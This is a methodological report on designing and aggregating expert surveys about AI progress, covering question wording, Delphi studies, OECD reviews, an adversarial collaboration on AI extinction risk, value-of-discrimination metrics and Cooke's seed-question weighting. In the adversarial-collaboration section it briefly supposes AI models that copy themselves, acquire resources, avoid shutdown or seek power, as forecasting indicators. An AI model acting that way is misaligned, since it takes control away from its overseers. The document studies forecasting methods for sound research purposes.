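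Differences between the respondents explain much of this gap. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which reports the figure of 2030, describes those forecasters' timelines as "fairly aggressive". They had chosen to take part in a survey about AI progress, whereas the institute selected its experts from several professions. Lifland and colleagues also wrote six months after the institute's survey and had just read METR's report on the speed of progress at Anthropic. The questions also differed, because the institute's experts had to predict when most of their panel would agree that the target had been met, which could be some time after it was met.

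Even a single publication may contain more than one definition. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the detailed version above in its main text, but a footnote describes a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is much harder than outperforming nine in ten people. Lifland and colleagues describe their target both as automating all white-collar work and as outperforming top experts at virtually all tasks. A reader could easily think the second description includes physical work such as surgery.

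Definitions in expert surveys can be ambiguous. Müller and Bostrom coined a new term because they thought "artificial general intelligence" would put some people off, but one expert replied that he couldn't tell what the "typical human" in their definition was. They later wished they had specified whether "most human professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs most people do.

A team that wants to compare its results with an older survey should copy that survey's definition word for word, even if it has flaws, and ask a second question with its preferred definition.

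### Remedies and their costs

Random assignment is the most reliable way to measure a wording effect, but it needs a lot of people. If organisers split a panel in half, the uncertainty in the difference between the halves is twice the uncertainty in the whole panel's average. If individual answers to a percentage question typically vary by 25 points around the mean, a panel of 339 could reliably detect a difference of about five points between two wordings. The 18 computer scientists who completed the OECD's long survey could detect only a difference of more than 20 points.

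Splitting the sample can also mislead readers about response rates. AI Impacts showed most questions to between 5% and 50% of respondents, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Some critics noticed that only a fraction of the respondents had answered each question and wrongly concluded that the rest had skipped it.

With a small group, an interviewer can ask each expert in both formats. If an expert says the chance will reach 50% in 20 years, the interviewer can later ask for the chance within 20 years. If she answers 30%, they can discuss the discrepancy, and she may settle on a number she trusts more than either. This takes time, and people who remember their first answer will try to match it, which hides the effect of the format. AI Impacts kept each respondent to one format throughout to avoid confusion. A team could randomize the order, use only the first answers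 to measure the effect, and use the reconciled answers as the forecast.

For a panel that surveys the same people every month, testing a few important questions may be enough. Murphy told Bouchard in November 2025 that the Forecasting Research Institute was testing framing within its panel and would publish more about the tests.

When two wordings give different answers, Adamczewski would report a combined estimate. He gives tasks and occupations equal weight, uses the median instead of the mean, and gets a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He argues that readers will remember one number whatever the authors do. He checked 20 papers that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for tasks or occupations. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the later date for occupations.

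A combined figure is a problem because neither group gave it. If researchers take "all tasks" and "all occupations" to mean different things, 2073 answers neither question, and it would have been different if the survey had included a third wording. It seems better to publish both dates in the same sentence, so that quoting only one is awkward.

Adamczewski's other proposal, to chart the middle half of the individual forecasts, has a stronger case. Earlier charts of the survey showed a narrow band around the average forecast. The band measured how precisely the survey had estimated that average, but a casual reader could mistake it for the range of expert opinion. For full automation by 2048, the middle half of forecasts runs from a 1% chance to a 60% chance. When he looked at occupations alone, he found that forecasts for 2080 and 2100 formed two clusters, near 0% and near 100%, so an average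 would be close to hardly any individual forecast.

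## Taking in concerns raised by other experts

The people who write a set of questions usually share some assumptions that careful wording won't expose but other experts can point out. These experts can object while the questions are still drafts, between two rounds of estimates, or after the team has published its results. The team can easily change a question in response to an early objection. After publication, a critic can usually change only how people read the results or the questions in the next survey. But critics who can see results often notice problems that everybody missed in the draft, as the Forecasting Research Institute found when it had to correct its scenario figures.

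### Reviewing the drafts

To review a draft survey, a team sends it to people who did not write it, asks them what is missing or wrong, and answers their comments before the survey opens. The OECD did something like this in 2023, when its Expert Group on AI Futures helped prepare a survey about what governments should prioritise. Members discussed the idea at their first meeting, then suggested and checked items in their own time. This produced 131 items: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 possible solutions. Members rated each item from 0 to 10 for importance and for "actionability", meaning how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve given the political will.

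The group met again that September to look at the early results, and the members had more objections. The OECD (2023) replied to most of them in its summary of the meeting.

| Concern | The OECD's reply |
|---|---|
| Readers may think low actionability means low priority | It would explain the term in its reports |
| The survey covers AI's impact but says little about its speed | Later forecasting work would focus on time horizons |
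| People favour subjects they already know, such as AI safety | Later discussions would start from hypothetical scenarios |
| Members should take the survey again, to show whether they have changed their minds | It would consider this |
| Funding and adoption deserve separate ratings | None recorded |

Members could have asked for questions about speed when they checked the draft, but the summary records them raising the point only after they had seen the results. A team could try to hear such objections earlier by showing reviewers a page of invented results with the draft and asking what they would still want to know.

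The summary attributes most concerns to "experts" or "some experts", because the meeting's rules forbade naming speakers. A reader can't tell whether two people or twenty wanted questions about speed. Organisers can publish how many experts raised each concern without naming them.

In March 2025 the same group reviewed a plan for the OECD's scenarios of AI capability. The plan had four levels for 2035, called plateau, incremental advance, substantial advance and transformative advance. It described each level by how well AI performs particular tasks, how many kinds of task it can do, and whether it learns continually from new experience. The OECD (2025) lists the members' main objections:

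- AI could advance so quickly that policy makers need scenarios for 2030, and perhaps 2027, as well as 2035.
- It was unclear how an incremental advance differs from a substantial one.
- Continual learning may be the wrong thing to track, since companies can get many of the same effects by updating their models regularly. Autonomy or long-range planning might be more relevant.
- The four levels form a single line from less capable to more capable, although futures with equally capable AI could differ greatly in regulation, adoption and reliability.

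Other members disagreed with the last point, arguing that scenarios need tight limits to be comparable. Someone then proposed covering technical capability first and adding the wider context in later work.

Hobbs and colleagues' paper, published eleven months later, is consistent with much of this advice. It covers the period to 2030 and focuses on capability. Its scenarios are easier to tell apart because each compares future progress with the current pace. The plan also included assessing how likely each scenario was, but the paper does not do this. The meeting summary records no objection to that part of the plan, so the change must have had another cause.

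### Discussion between rounds of estimates

In a Delphi study or an IDEA exercise, experts give a second private answer, so they can change their minds without admitting it in front of colleagues.

Organisers can use the same procedure to decide what to ask. In *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) used a Delphi study to choose priorities for research on AI forecasting. They invited 32 people with experience in economics, technology forecasting or AI forecasting, and 15 took part. In the first round, participants wrote as much as they liked about which questions and methods researchers should prioritise and which important topics people were neglecting. Four facilitators merged duplicates, grouped related ideas and sent the list back for comment. Twelve of the 15 then rated the items from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility.

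The question of how to check the quality of AI progress forecasts scored highest for importance, at 4.62, followed by how to use forecasts to inform decision-makers, at 4.54. In the open first round, experts also raised subjects that a questionnaire writer could easily forget, such as which forecasts might be dangerous to publish.

The ranking is less informative than the list itself. Many participants left items blank, so only eight people rated each of the top two. The standard error of the top score is about 0.26, or three times the gap between first and second place. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also suspect that people who produce forecasts were more eager to take part than people who study them. They warn against dismissing low-scoring items, because at least one expert thought each was worth proposing.

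### The OECD's ratings of AI on adult skills tests

The OECD's skills project shows how much discussion can help when experts keep disagreeing. In a 2016 pilot, computer scientists met for two days to judge, with a yes, no or maybe, whether AI could answer the questions in the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which tests reading and arithmetic with tasks from work and daily life. The OECD repeated the exercise in 2021 with the same instructions, but the experts completed a survey and then met online.

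According to the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023), the experts' ratings implied that AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy and between 57% and 88% in numeracy. The experts expected AI to solve both tests completely by 2026.

In their written reasons and in the meeting, the experts largely agreed about what AI could do with the numeracy questions, but their ratings still differed. Baret and colleagues trace this disagreement mostly to confusion about whether to rate a system built for those exact questions or one with broader ability. Some experts also thought the million-dollar development budget was unrealistic. The experts' knowledge differed too. A specialist in language might not have heard about recent progress in computer vision, which matters if a question includes a picture.

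They changed the instructions for later studies, which covered a school science test and tasks from various occupations as well as the adult tests:

- A background document explained what each test measures and how examiners mark it, with sample questions to show the range of abilities involved.
- In the science study, experts had to describe a single AI system that would take the whole test, and then rate that system.
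- In the study of occupations, the budget limit disappeared. Experts could assume any amount of development work, provided it used established techniques.
- The project also moved towards asking experts how confident they were that AI could do a task, with "don't know" as an option.

The early studies relied on a core group of 10 to 15 people, so the team tried to recruit many more for the science test. It randomly assigned the experienced computer scientists to be offered €800, co-authorship of a report, both or neither. More than half of those offered only the money finished the survey, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship. Baret and colleagues concluded that a small group gives much the same overall result as a large one. Since the gaps in knowledge lay between specialisms, a team with a limited budget would probably do better to cover every relevant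 specialism than to double the size of its panel.

Between 2016 and 2021–22, the experts came to agree more about literacy but not about numeracy. The organisers may have had little to do with the greater agreement on literacy, because the 2021 survey still used the old instructions and AI had become much better at reading since 2016. Experts have less to disagree about when a system can answer nearly every question. Ratings continued to vary widely in every later study.

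The OECD eventually replaced expert ratings as its main measure of AI with published test results, which the experts had already kept citing to explain their ratings. Experts now help to select and interpret those results, and they still rate AI directly in areas without good tests.

### Whether exchange makes estimates more accurate

To find out whether exchanging views brings experts closer to the truth, and not just to each other, researchers need to ask questions with known answers and vary what the experts learn between rounds.

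*The Delphi Method, IV* (Dalkey, Brown and Cochran, 1970) describes an early RAND experiment in which people answered 20 general knowledge questions and were given the median and spread of the group's answers. Also telling each person where their answer ranked in the group made no difference to accuracy. Adding a relevant fact instead produced a statistically significant improvement in accuracy, and people changed more of their answers.

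Reasons seem to help in a similar way. In a 1996 experiment, Gene Rowe and George Wright compared forecasters who saw other people's reasons with forecasters who saw only other people's forecasts. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often, but when they did, the new forecasts tended to be more accurate. A forecaster who sees reasons can assess them before deciding whether to change her forecast, which she can't do with a median alone.

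Fewer studies have tested this on working experts. Meijering and Tobi (2016) ran a real Delphi study in which some experts received reasons and statistics and others received only reasons. They compared how many experts dropped out, how much the rest changed their opinions and how much agreement increased, but these outcomes don't show whether anyone's answers improved.

The Great Barrier Reef test of the IDEA protocol did measure accuracy. Hemming and colleagues found that discussion cleared up ambiguous wording and that both individual and group estimates improved in the second round. But every group held a discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second try. Clearing up ambiguity may be the more useful benefit for a team writing questions about AI, since ambiguity was a problem in the skills project.

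All these questions had answers that somebody could look up or would soon know. Discussion helped much less on a question about the end of the century. From June to October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked specialists and superforecasters to estimate threats to humanity and paid them for sharing persuasive arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%.

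### Criticism after publication

Publishing results brings criticism from people the organisers would not have thought to invite. Some criticisms require only a correction to the text, and others require a new analysis of the existing answers. Some can be settled only by a new study, and the institute ran one in response to criticism of its tournament.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes several of these critics. Damien Laird wrote that team discussions had faded as the tournament went on. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a few months of discussing them alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, a participant, said he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. If these critics were right, better-informed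 people with more time should have come closer to agreement.

The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposite sides of a dispute work together to find out why they disagree. Alexander and McCluskey didn't publish their comments until that July, so the organisers must have anticipated these objections or heard them elsewhere. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of the concerned participants.

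Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on a private forum and questioned outside specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's position.

The two groups learned to state each other's best arguments well, but their forecasts changed little. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, defined to include a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and three of the six people who lowered their estimates gave the political response to AI as the reason, rather than anything the sceptics had said. Misunderstanding therefore explains little of the gap, at least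 among these 22 people, although Rosenberg and colleagues accept that deeper understanding might take longer.

Such stubbornness is common even among academics who can run experiments to settle their disputes. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had tried the method, found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and about 41% said it was complicated.

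The groups agreed more once the organisers lengthened the time horizon. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a halving of the population, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected it in 2045. Much of the apparent dispute over whether AI is dangerous was about timing, which questions about 2100 alone would not have shown.

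### Value of discrimination

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides closer. Value of information measures how much one person expects to learn, so it can't identify these events. Rosenberg and colleagues used a second measure, value of discrimination (VOD), which is how much two people's disagreement about the target should shrink on average once they know the answer to an indicator question.

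The gap between two people who give the target probabilities a and b is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D, added up in both directions:

gap = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

VOD compares the gap now with the average gap after the indicator c resolves:

VOD = gap now − (P(c) × gap if c + P(not c) × gap if not c)

The two people should end up closer together if the VOD is positive and further apart if it is negative. They will usually disagree about P(c) as well, so Rosenberg and colleagues use the geometric mean of the two people's odds.

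The strongest question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the typical pair, a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael, the numbers were:

| | Now | If METR finds these abilities | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake's estimate of catastrophe | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
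| Yael's estimate of catastrophe | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |
| Gap in bits | 1.64 | 2.31 | 1.33 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, so the compromise is 22%. The average future gap is then 0.22 × 2.31 + 0.78 × 1.33 = 1.55 bits. Before rounding, that is 5.35% smaller than the current gap, so the best question the project found would resolve about a twentieth of the disagreement, or roughly one percentage point out of 23.

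That small gain would probably come from Yael moving towards Blake's view, rather than from both of them compromising. They both expect METR not to find the dangerous abilities, and that result would reassure Yael. If METR did find them, Yael would become more worried and Blake would barely react, so they would disagree more.

A question that is very informative for one side can have a negative VOD, meaning that its answer is expected to widen the disagreement. The concerned group expected to learn more from whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own risk estimates by 2030 than from any other question due by then, but the median sceptic expected to learn nothing from it. In the typical pair, the concerned participant's risk estimate was 30%, and it would fall to 15% if the researchers changed their minds and rise to 34% if they didn't. The sceptic's estimate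 was close to zero, and the sceptic saw only a 1% chance that the researchers would change their minds. A compromise between the pair's probabilities for that change makes the rise far more likely than the fall, so their disagreement is expected to grow by about 10%. Teams should therefore rank questions by VOD if they want to settle a dispute, and by value of information if they want to inform one group of readers.

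The figure of 5% may be low because events before 2030 are weak evidence about 2100, or because the participants missed better questions. Rosenberg and colleagues also scored each question separately, so they can't say how much several answers together would resolve.

*The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, a forum essay, praises this study for showing what forecasters disagree about better than similar projects do, but argues that readers still can't use its list of questions to improve their own picture of the world. The objection is fair for the 33 questions on which participants spent ten minutes each, because they wrote only brief reasons. The project's best question also needed a clearer definition, since another reader couldn't tell whether "avoid being shut down" meant starting a spare copy on another server or breaking into secure computing clusters, which would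 be far harder.

### Who gets to raise concerns

The questions a team collects will reflect the concerns of the experts it consults. Most of the experts in the conditional tree interviews were already worried about AI. Of their questions, 20% covered alignment and another 20% covered harms, compared with 12% and 7% of popular questions on forecasting sites. McCaslin and colleagues found that the popular questions more often dealt with advances in AI itself (48% against 36%) or with society, politics and economics (33% against 24%).

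The interviews arguably filled a gap left by forecasting sites, where people choose what to forecast and may prefer questions that are fun, topical or easy to settle. Questions about whether an AI system is aligned are none of these, so a shortage of them doesn't show that the subject is unimportant. The superforecasters in the same study don't share the experts' fears, but they gave some of their highest ratings to questions about harm. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration also wanted to know whether AI would swing an election by itself, and whether developers would have to shut down a system that was seeking power.

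The other reading is that the interviews introduced a bias. Frightened people can easily imagine harms, and the interviewers had asked them for events that would raise their estimates. Questions about alignment also mattered mainly to people who were already worried. The superforecasters, unlike the experts, expected to learn very little from whether anyone had built a capable, aligned AI by 2070. In the adversarial collaboration, a solution to the alignment problem that worked in theory would have cut the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 2%, but would not have changed the median sceptic's estimate.

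The evidence favours the first reading for harms, though it comes from a handful of superforecasters. For alignment, the answer depends on whose uncertainty the team wants to reduce. Such questions are reasonable in a survey for AI safety researchers, but a government reading the results should know that sceptics would learn little from them. Forecasting sites aren't a neutral standard either, since their users also choose to take part.

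To balance its questions, a team can ask the same number of people from each side of the debate to propose indicators, then have each side rate the whole list. It should include people who expect AI to go well and ask what would change their minds. Without them, the list may contain many warnings and few signs of safety.

Reviewers should also be careful not to judge a concern by who raised it. Of the possible events before 2030, each group in the adversarial collaboration expected to learn most from people like themselves changing their minds. The sceptics would pay close attention to superforecasters, and the concerned group to alignment researchers. A team can reduce this effect by having one person collect the concerns and remove the names before the others decide what to do.

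Few people know enough about AI to help, and each request uses up some of their patience. Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider this a serious risk of consulting widely and advise people who have never questioned experts to practise on doctoral students first.

### Keeping a log of concerns

Organisers who collect comments in emails and meetings tend to act on the ones they remember. A log prevents this. For each concern, it should record what the critic said, how many others agreed, which question it affects, what the team decided and why. The person who wrote the question should not make the decision alone. There are four possible decisions:

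- Change a definition, if people who agree about the facts could give different answers, or if the question misses cases that should count.
- Add an indicator, if the concern points to something that would change people's estimates but that no question measures.
- Add a condition, if the forecast depends heavily on an outside event. The team then asks for a forecast assuming that the event happens, and another assuming that it doesn't.
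- Leave the question alone, and record why.

Concerns from the OECD's meeting in March 2025 show how this could work for a forecasting team with a similar plan.

| Concern | Decision | What the team would do |
|---|---|---|
| Regular updates may have much the same effect as continual learning | Change a definition | Ask what the system can do, however it learned |
| A plateau would probably mean that investment in AI had collapsed | Add an indicator | Ask about total spending on AI |
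| Progress depends on how governments regulate AI | Add a condition | Ask for forecasts with and without a legal limit on training |
| The scenarios leave out how widely people use AI | Leave it alone | Note that the target is capability, and return to adoption in the next survey |

Suppose the research funder has come across the concern about continual learning. One of its indicators for the target, AI producing most new theorems by 2035, is whether a leading company will release a model by the end of 2028 that learns continually from its own work. A mathematician gives the target a 30% chance and this indicator a 25% chance. Her estimate for the target would rise to 45% if a leading company released such a model by then and fall to 25% if none did.

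Two of the five reviewers object that a company could get the same result as continual learning by retraining its model every month. Before deciding, the team asks the mathematician why continual learning matters to her. She explains that researchers build on what they and their colleagues proved last month, and an AI that can't do this will fall behind. She doesn't care how the system acquires the knowledge, but she wouldn't be impressed by one that had to look everything up.

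The team rewrites the question to ask whether, by the end of 2028, an AI system will solve at least half of a set of problems that depend on theorems less than two months old, without looking anything up. A model that learns continually could pass, and so could one retrained every month. The mathematician gives the new version a 50% chance. If a system passed, her estimate for the target would still rise to 45%, but if none did, her estimate would now fall to 15%. The new question's value of information is 9.1% of the maximum, compared with 2.8% for the old one.

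| Field | Entry in the log |
|---|---|
| Concern | Monthly retraining would have the same effect as continual learning |
| Support | Two of five reviewers |
| Question affected | Continual learning by the end of 2028 |
| Decision | Changed the definition from how the system learns to what it can do |
| Reason | The expert who proposed the indicator cares about recent knowledge, whatever its source |
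| Check | Her value of information rose from 2.8% to 9.1% of the maximum |

If her numbers had stayed the same, the team could have kept the simpler wording and recorded that the objection made no difference to her. The team should still try both versions on a few other mathematicians, because so far only her answers show an improvement. It can publish the log with its forecasts, so that later critics can see which objections it has already considered and judge its reasons.

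## Assembling and testing the full set of questions

Questions that each have a high value of information can still make a poor survey, because they might all track the same development or all resolve years after the decision they were meant to inform. A team therefore has to check the set as a whole and fit it into the time its experts will give.

The research funder can check coverage by listing the drivers of its target (AI producing most new theorems unaided by 2035), putting each question next to the driver it informs, and looking for drivers without a question. Murphy and colleagues sort their questions into five categories: inputs such as investment and electricity, capabilities, adoption, effects on society, and scenarios that bundle several outcomes.

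The organisers also use one survey to find questions for the next. In their first survey, experts described the main cognitive limitations of AI in their own words. The organisers listed these limitations, such as made-up facts and a lack of long-term memory, and asked in the second survey what share of the panel would call each one serious at the end of 2030.

### Two indicators that move together

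Suppose the funder already asks whether a leading journal will publish a paper whose problem an AI system both chose and solved. The sceptical mathematician gives this a 30% chance by 2028, and such a paper would raise her estimate for the target from 10% to 20%. The funder has room for one more question and could ask either whether a second leading journal will publish such a paper or whether the average cost of an AI-written proof will fall below $100.

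She gives each candidate a 30% chance, and either would raise her estimate to 20%. Alone, each is therefore worth 6.7% of the maximum, the same as the original question. Their values differ only when each is combined with the first journal. The table divides 1,000 imagined futures according to her beliefs.

| By the end of 2028 | Second journal: futures | Her estimate for the target | Cost of a proof: futures | Her estimate for the target |
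|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both events happen | 270 | 21% | 100 | 36% |
| Only one happens | 60 | 13% | 400 | 12% |
| Neither happens | 670 | 5% | 500 | 3% |

Adding the second journal raises the value of information from 6.7% to 7.2% of the maximum. The two journals nearly always do the same thing, so once she knows about one, she learns almost nothing from the other. Adding the cost question raises the value of information to 13.0%.

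An interviewer can spot this without the arithmetic by asking how likely the second event would be if the first had happened. The mathematician, who gave each event 30% before, would now say 90% for the second journal and 33% for the cost. Some connection is unavoidable, because two good indicators of the same target will tend to occur together, but a jump from 30% to 90% means the second question largely repeats the first.

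Benchmarks overlap because a better model usually scores higher on many of them at once. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one remedy. Its method has experts judge what an attacker could do with an AI system that can solve a given benchmark task. To choose the tasks, the paper ranks them by difficulty and picks some at even intervals. If a chosen task overlaps heavily with the others, the paper swaps it for a neighbour of similar difficulty that needs different skills.

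Some overlap is deliberate. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), removed near-duplicate attack scenarios and kept nine. These include two pairs in which the scenarios differ mainly in the size of the victim, to test whether AI lets the same attackers take on larger, better-defended targets.

### Dates and the experts' time

Murphy and colleagues tell panellists to expect each survey to take 30 to 40 minutes. The median superforecaster took 90 minutes, the median expert 44 and the median member of the public 29. The timer stopped whenever someone left the page, even to do research, so the real times are probably longer. The surveys had five or six questions, so the median expert spent about eight minutes on each, including the written rationale.

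Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys. Even so, 23% fewer completed the second survey than the first, although completion fell by only another 4% in the third. A question with three percentiles for each of three dates requires nine numbers, so a team short of time can drop a date before dropping a question.

People will sometimes do more for a project with a clear end. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 24 kinds of risk, 214 of 272 experts (79%) completed all three rounds. The cyber risk project required much more work. Its models often have tens of quantities to estimate, each at five levels of AI capability, and the four-step IDEA format needs four numbers for each estimate, so ten quantities would require 200 numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* estimates that one risk model takes up to a month of part-time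 work. The organisers reduced the work by not asking how much AI would help with steps that already succeed more than 85% of the time.

Near dates let a team score its experts and correct its questions, while distant dates are often the ones that matter for the decision. Murphy and colleagues use dates from the end of 2025 to 2040. A 44-minute survey for the funder might look like this:

| Question | What it covers | Settled at the end of | Minutes |
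|---|---|---|---|
| Best value on a mathematics index | Capability | 2027 | 7 |
| Share of mathematicians who use AI daily | Adoption | 2027 | 6 |
| Average cost of an AI-written proof | Cost | 2028 | 6 |
| Journal paper whose problem an AI chose and solved | Independence and acceptance | 2028 | 8 |
| AI solves problems that depend on recent theorems | Use of new knowledge | 2028 | 8 |
| AI produces most new theorems unaided | The target | 2035 | 9 |

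The minutes are guesses, and a pilot test should replace them with measured times. The set should include the target question, even though nobody can score it for years, so that the funder can see whether the other answers are changing anyone's view of it.

### How Cooke's method turns seed questions into weights

After collecting the answers, the team has to combine them. The simplest method is to weight them equally. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains how Cooke's classical model calculates unequal weights from seed questions.

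An expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for a seed question divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert judges her own uncertainty well, 5% of the true values should fall below her 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, 45% between the 50th and the 95th, and 5% above the 95th. The organisers count how many true values fell in each interval and calculate how far the observed shares are from the expected ones:

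gap = 2 × number of seed questions × sum over the four intervals of [observed share × ln(observed share ÷ expected share)]

An interval with no hits adds zero. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a gap at least this large by bad luck. Organisers get it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard statistical table. With ten seed questions, two experts might compare as follows:

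| Where the true value fell | Expected out of 10 | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 5th to 50th | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 50th to 95th | 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Above the 95th | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Gap | | 0.89 | 21.1 |
| Calibration score | | 0.83 | 0.0001 |

Expert A has the best score possible with ten questions, because the number of hits must be a whole number. Expert B's ranges missed seven of the ten true values, when they should have missed about one.

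An expert could get a good calibration score with very wide ranges, so the method also has an information score, which rewards narrow ones. For each question it compares the probability in each interval with the share of the whole range that the interval covers:

information = sum over the four intervals of [expected share × ln(expected share ÷ share of the range)]

On a scale from 0 to 100, percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while percentiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. The organisers average this over the questions. An expert's weight is then proportional to

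calibration score × information score

if her calibration score reaches a cut-off, and zero if it doesn't. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands and information scores rarely differ by more than a few times, so calibration dominates. To choose the cut-off, the software usually tries each expert's calibration score in turn, treats the resulting combination as a virtual expert, and keeps the one that does best on the seed questions.

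### Changing two seed questions

This example adds an Expert C, and all three experts have estimated what share of new theorems AI will produce unaided in 2035. It uses a fixed cut-off of 0.05 to keep the arithmetic short.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI's share exceeds half | 20% | 95% | 70% |
| Information score | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Hits on the original ten questions | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 4, 2, 1, 3 | 2, 4, 4, 0 |
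| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0001 | 0.30 |
| Weight | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Hits after replacing two questions | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4, 2, 1, 3 | 1, 4, 4, 1 |
| Calibration score | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.83 |
| Weight | 8% | 0% | 92% |

With the original questions, the combined chance is 0.67 × 20% + 0.33 × 70% = 36%. The organisers then replace two of the ten questions. Expert A's ranges contained both old answers but miss both new ones, while Expert C does slightly better on the new pair. The combined chance rises to 66%, although no one has changed their mind about theorems and the information scores are unchanged. Equal weights would give 62% in both cases.

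Real weights can vary even more. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, describe a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions. They calculated the experts' weights for each of the 560 ways to choose 13 of the 16 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which questions were used.

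### Whether the weights improve forecasts

Researchers can rarely check forecasts on the questions of interest, so they use most of the seed questions to set the weights and test the combined forecasts on the rest. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, did this for 33 studies, and performance weights beat equal weights in 26. Cooke and colleagues extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result this one-sided would be about one in five million.

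Performance-weighted forecasts scored higher overall than equal-weighted ones on the held-out questions because their ranges were narrower. Their average calibration score was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54, but they were informative enough to have a higher product of calibration and informativeness.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether experts differ in skill or were lucky with the questions. They shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel, a thousand times per study. The real panel's average calibration score landed in the top 5% of shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 studies, while luck alone should have produced that result in two or three.

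This is strong evidence that skill at judging uncertainty varies and that seed questions can detect it. But Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both papers, and earlier tests by other researchers gave mixed results. According to Colson and Cooke, Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but none when they expanded the set to 40. Both tests removed one seed question at a time, and Colson and Cooke argue that this is biased against performance weights.

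Another objection is that ten questions can't separate a good expert from a fairly good one. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe that it would take 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration. In an example from Hanea and Nane, two imaginary experts give the same ranges for ten questions but different medians for four of them. One expert's four medians are exactly right, which puts those answers in a lower interval and cuts her calibration score from 0.83 to 0.39. Hanea and Nane therefore advise against reading much into differences between scores above 0.05.

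The method also assumes that the seed questions are independent, but often they aren't. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, examined three studies that asked for the same kinds of figure in several regions and periods. A surprise such as a worldwide surge in terrorism would make every expert miss many questions in the same direction. He estimates that the 18 to 21 seed questions in these studies provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. As with the journal problem, this makes good experts look bad. In his simulations, a test that should have failed 5% of perfectly calibrated experts failed up to 68%.

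Calleo's simulations also suggest weighting experts by performance without a cut-off. With the cut-off chosen by the software, nearly all the weight went to one or two of the eight experts, and errors on new questions ranged from 6% lower to 1% higher than with equal weights. With no cut-off, errors were 16% to 19% lower than with equal weights. In these simulations, reducing the influence of poor judges helped much more than trying to identify the single best one. A team could publish the equally weighted forecast next to the performance-weighted one, and recalculate the weights without each seed question in turn to see how much the forecast changes.

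### What could serve as seed questions for AI

The best seed questions cover the same subject as the target questions and have answers that will come out soon after the survey. Hanea and Nane also want them to have the same format as the target questions and to be varied enough to require judgement as well as memory. For AI, a team could ask about a forthcoming test score, the share of businesses using AI in the next government survey, or a chip company's next quarterly revenue. Questions about past facts are riskier because experts can look up the answers. If a team asks them remotely, Hanea and Nane want a facilitator on the call while the expert answers.

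Ten benchmark scores for one new model would be a poor set of seed questions, because if the model is unexpectedly good, everyone who expected slow progress will miss all ten. Adding more questions of the same kind helps less and less. Calleo calculates that if every pair of seed questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, even a very large set is equivalent to at most about 15 independent questions.

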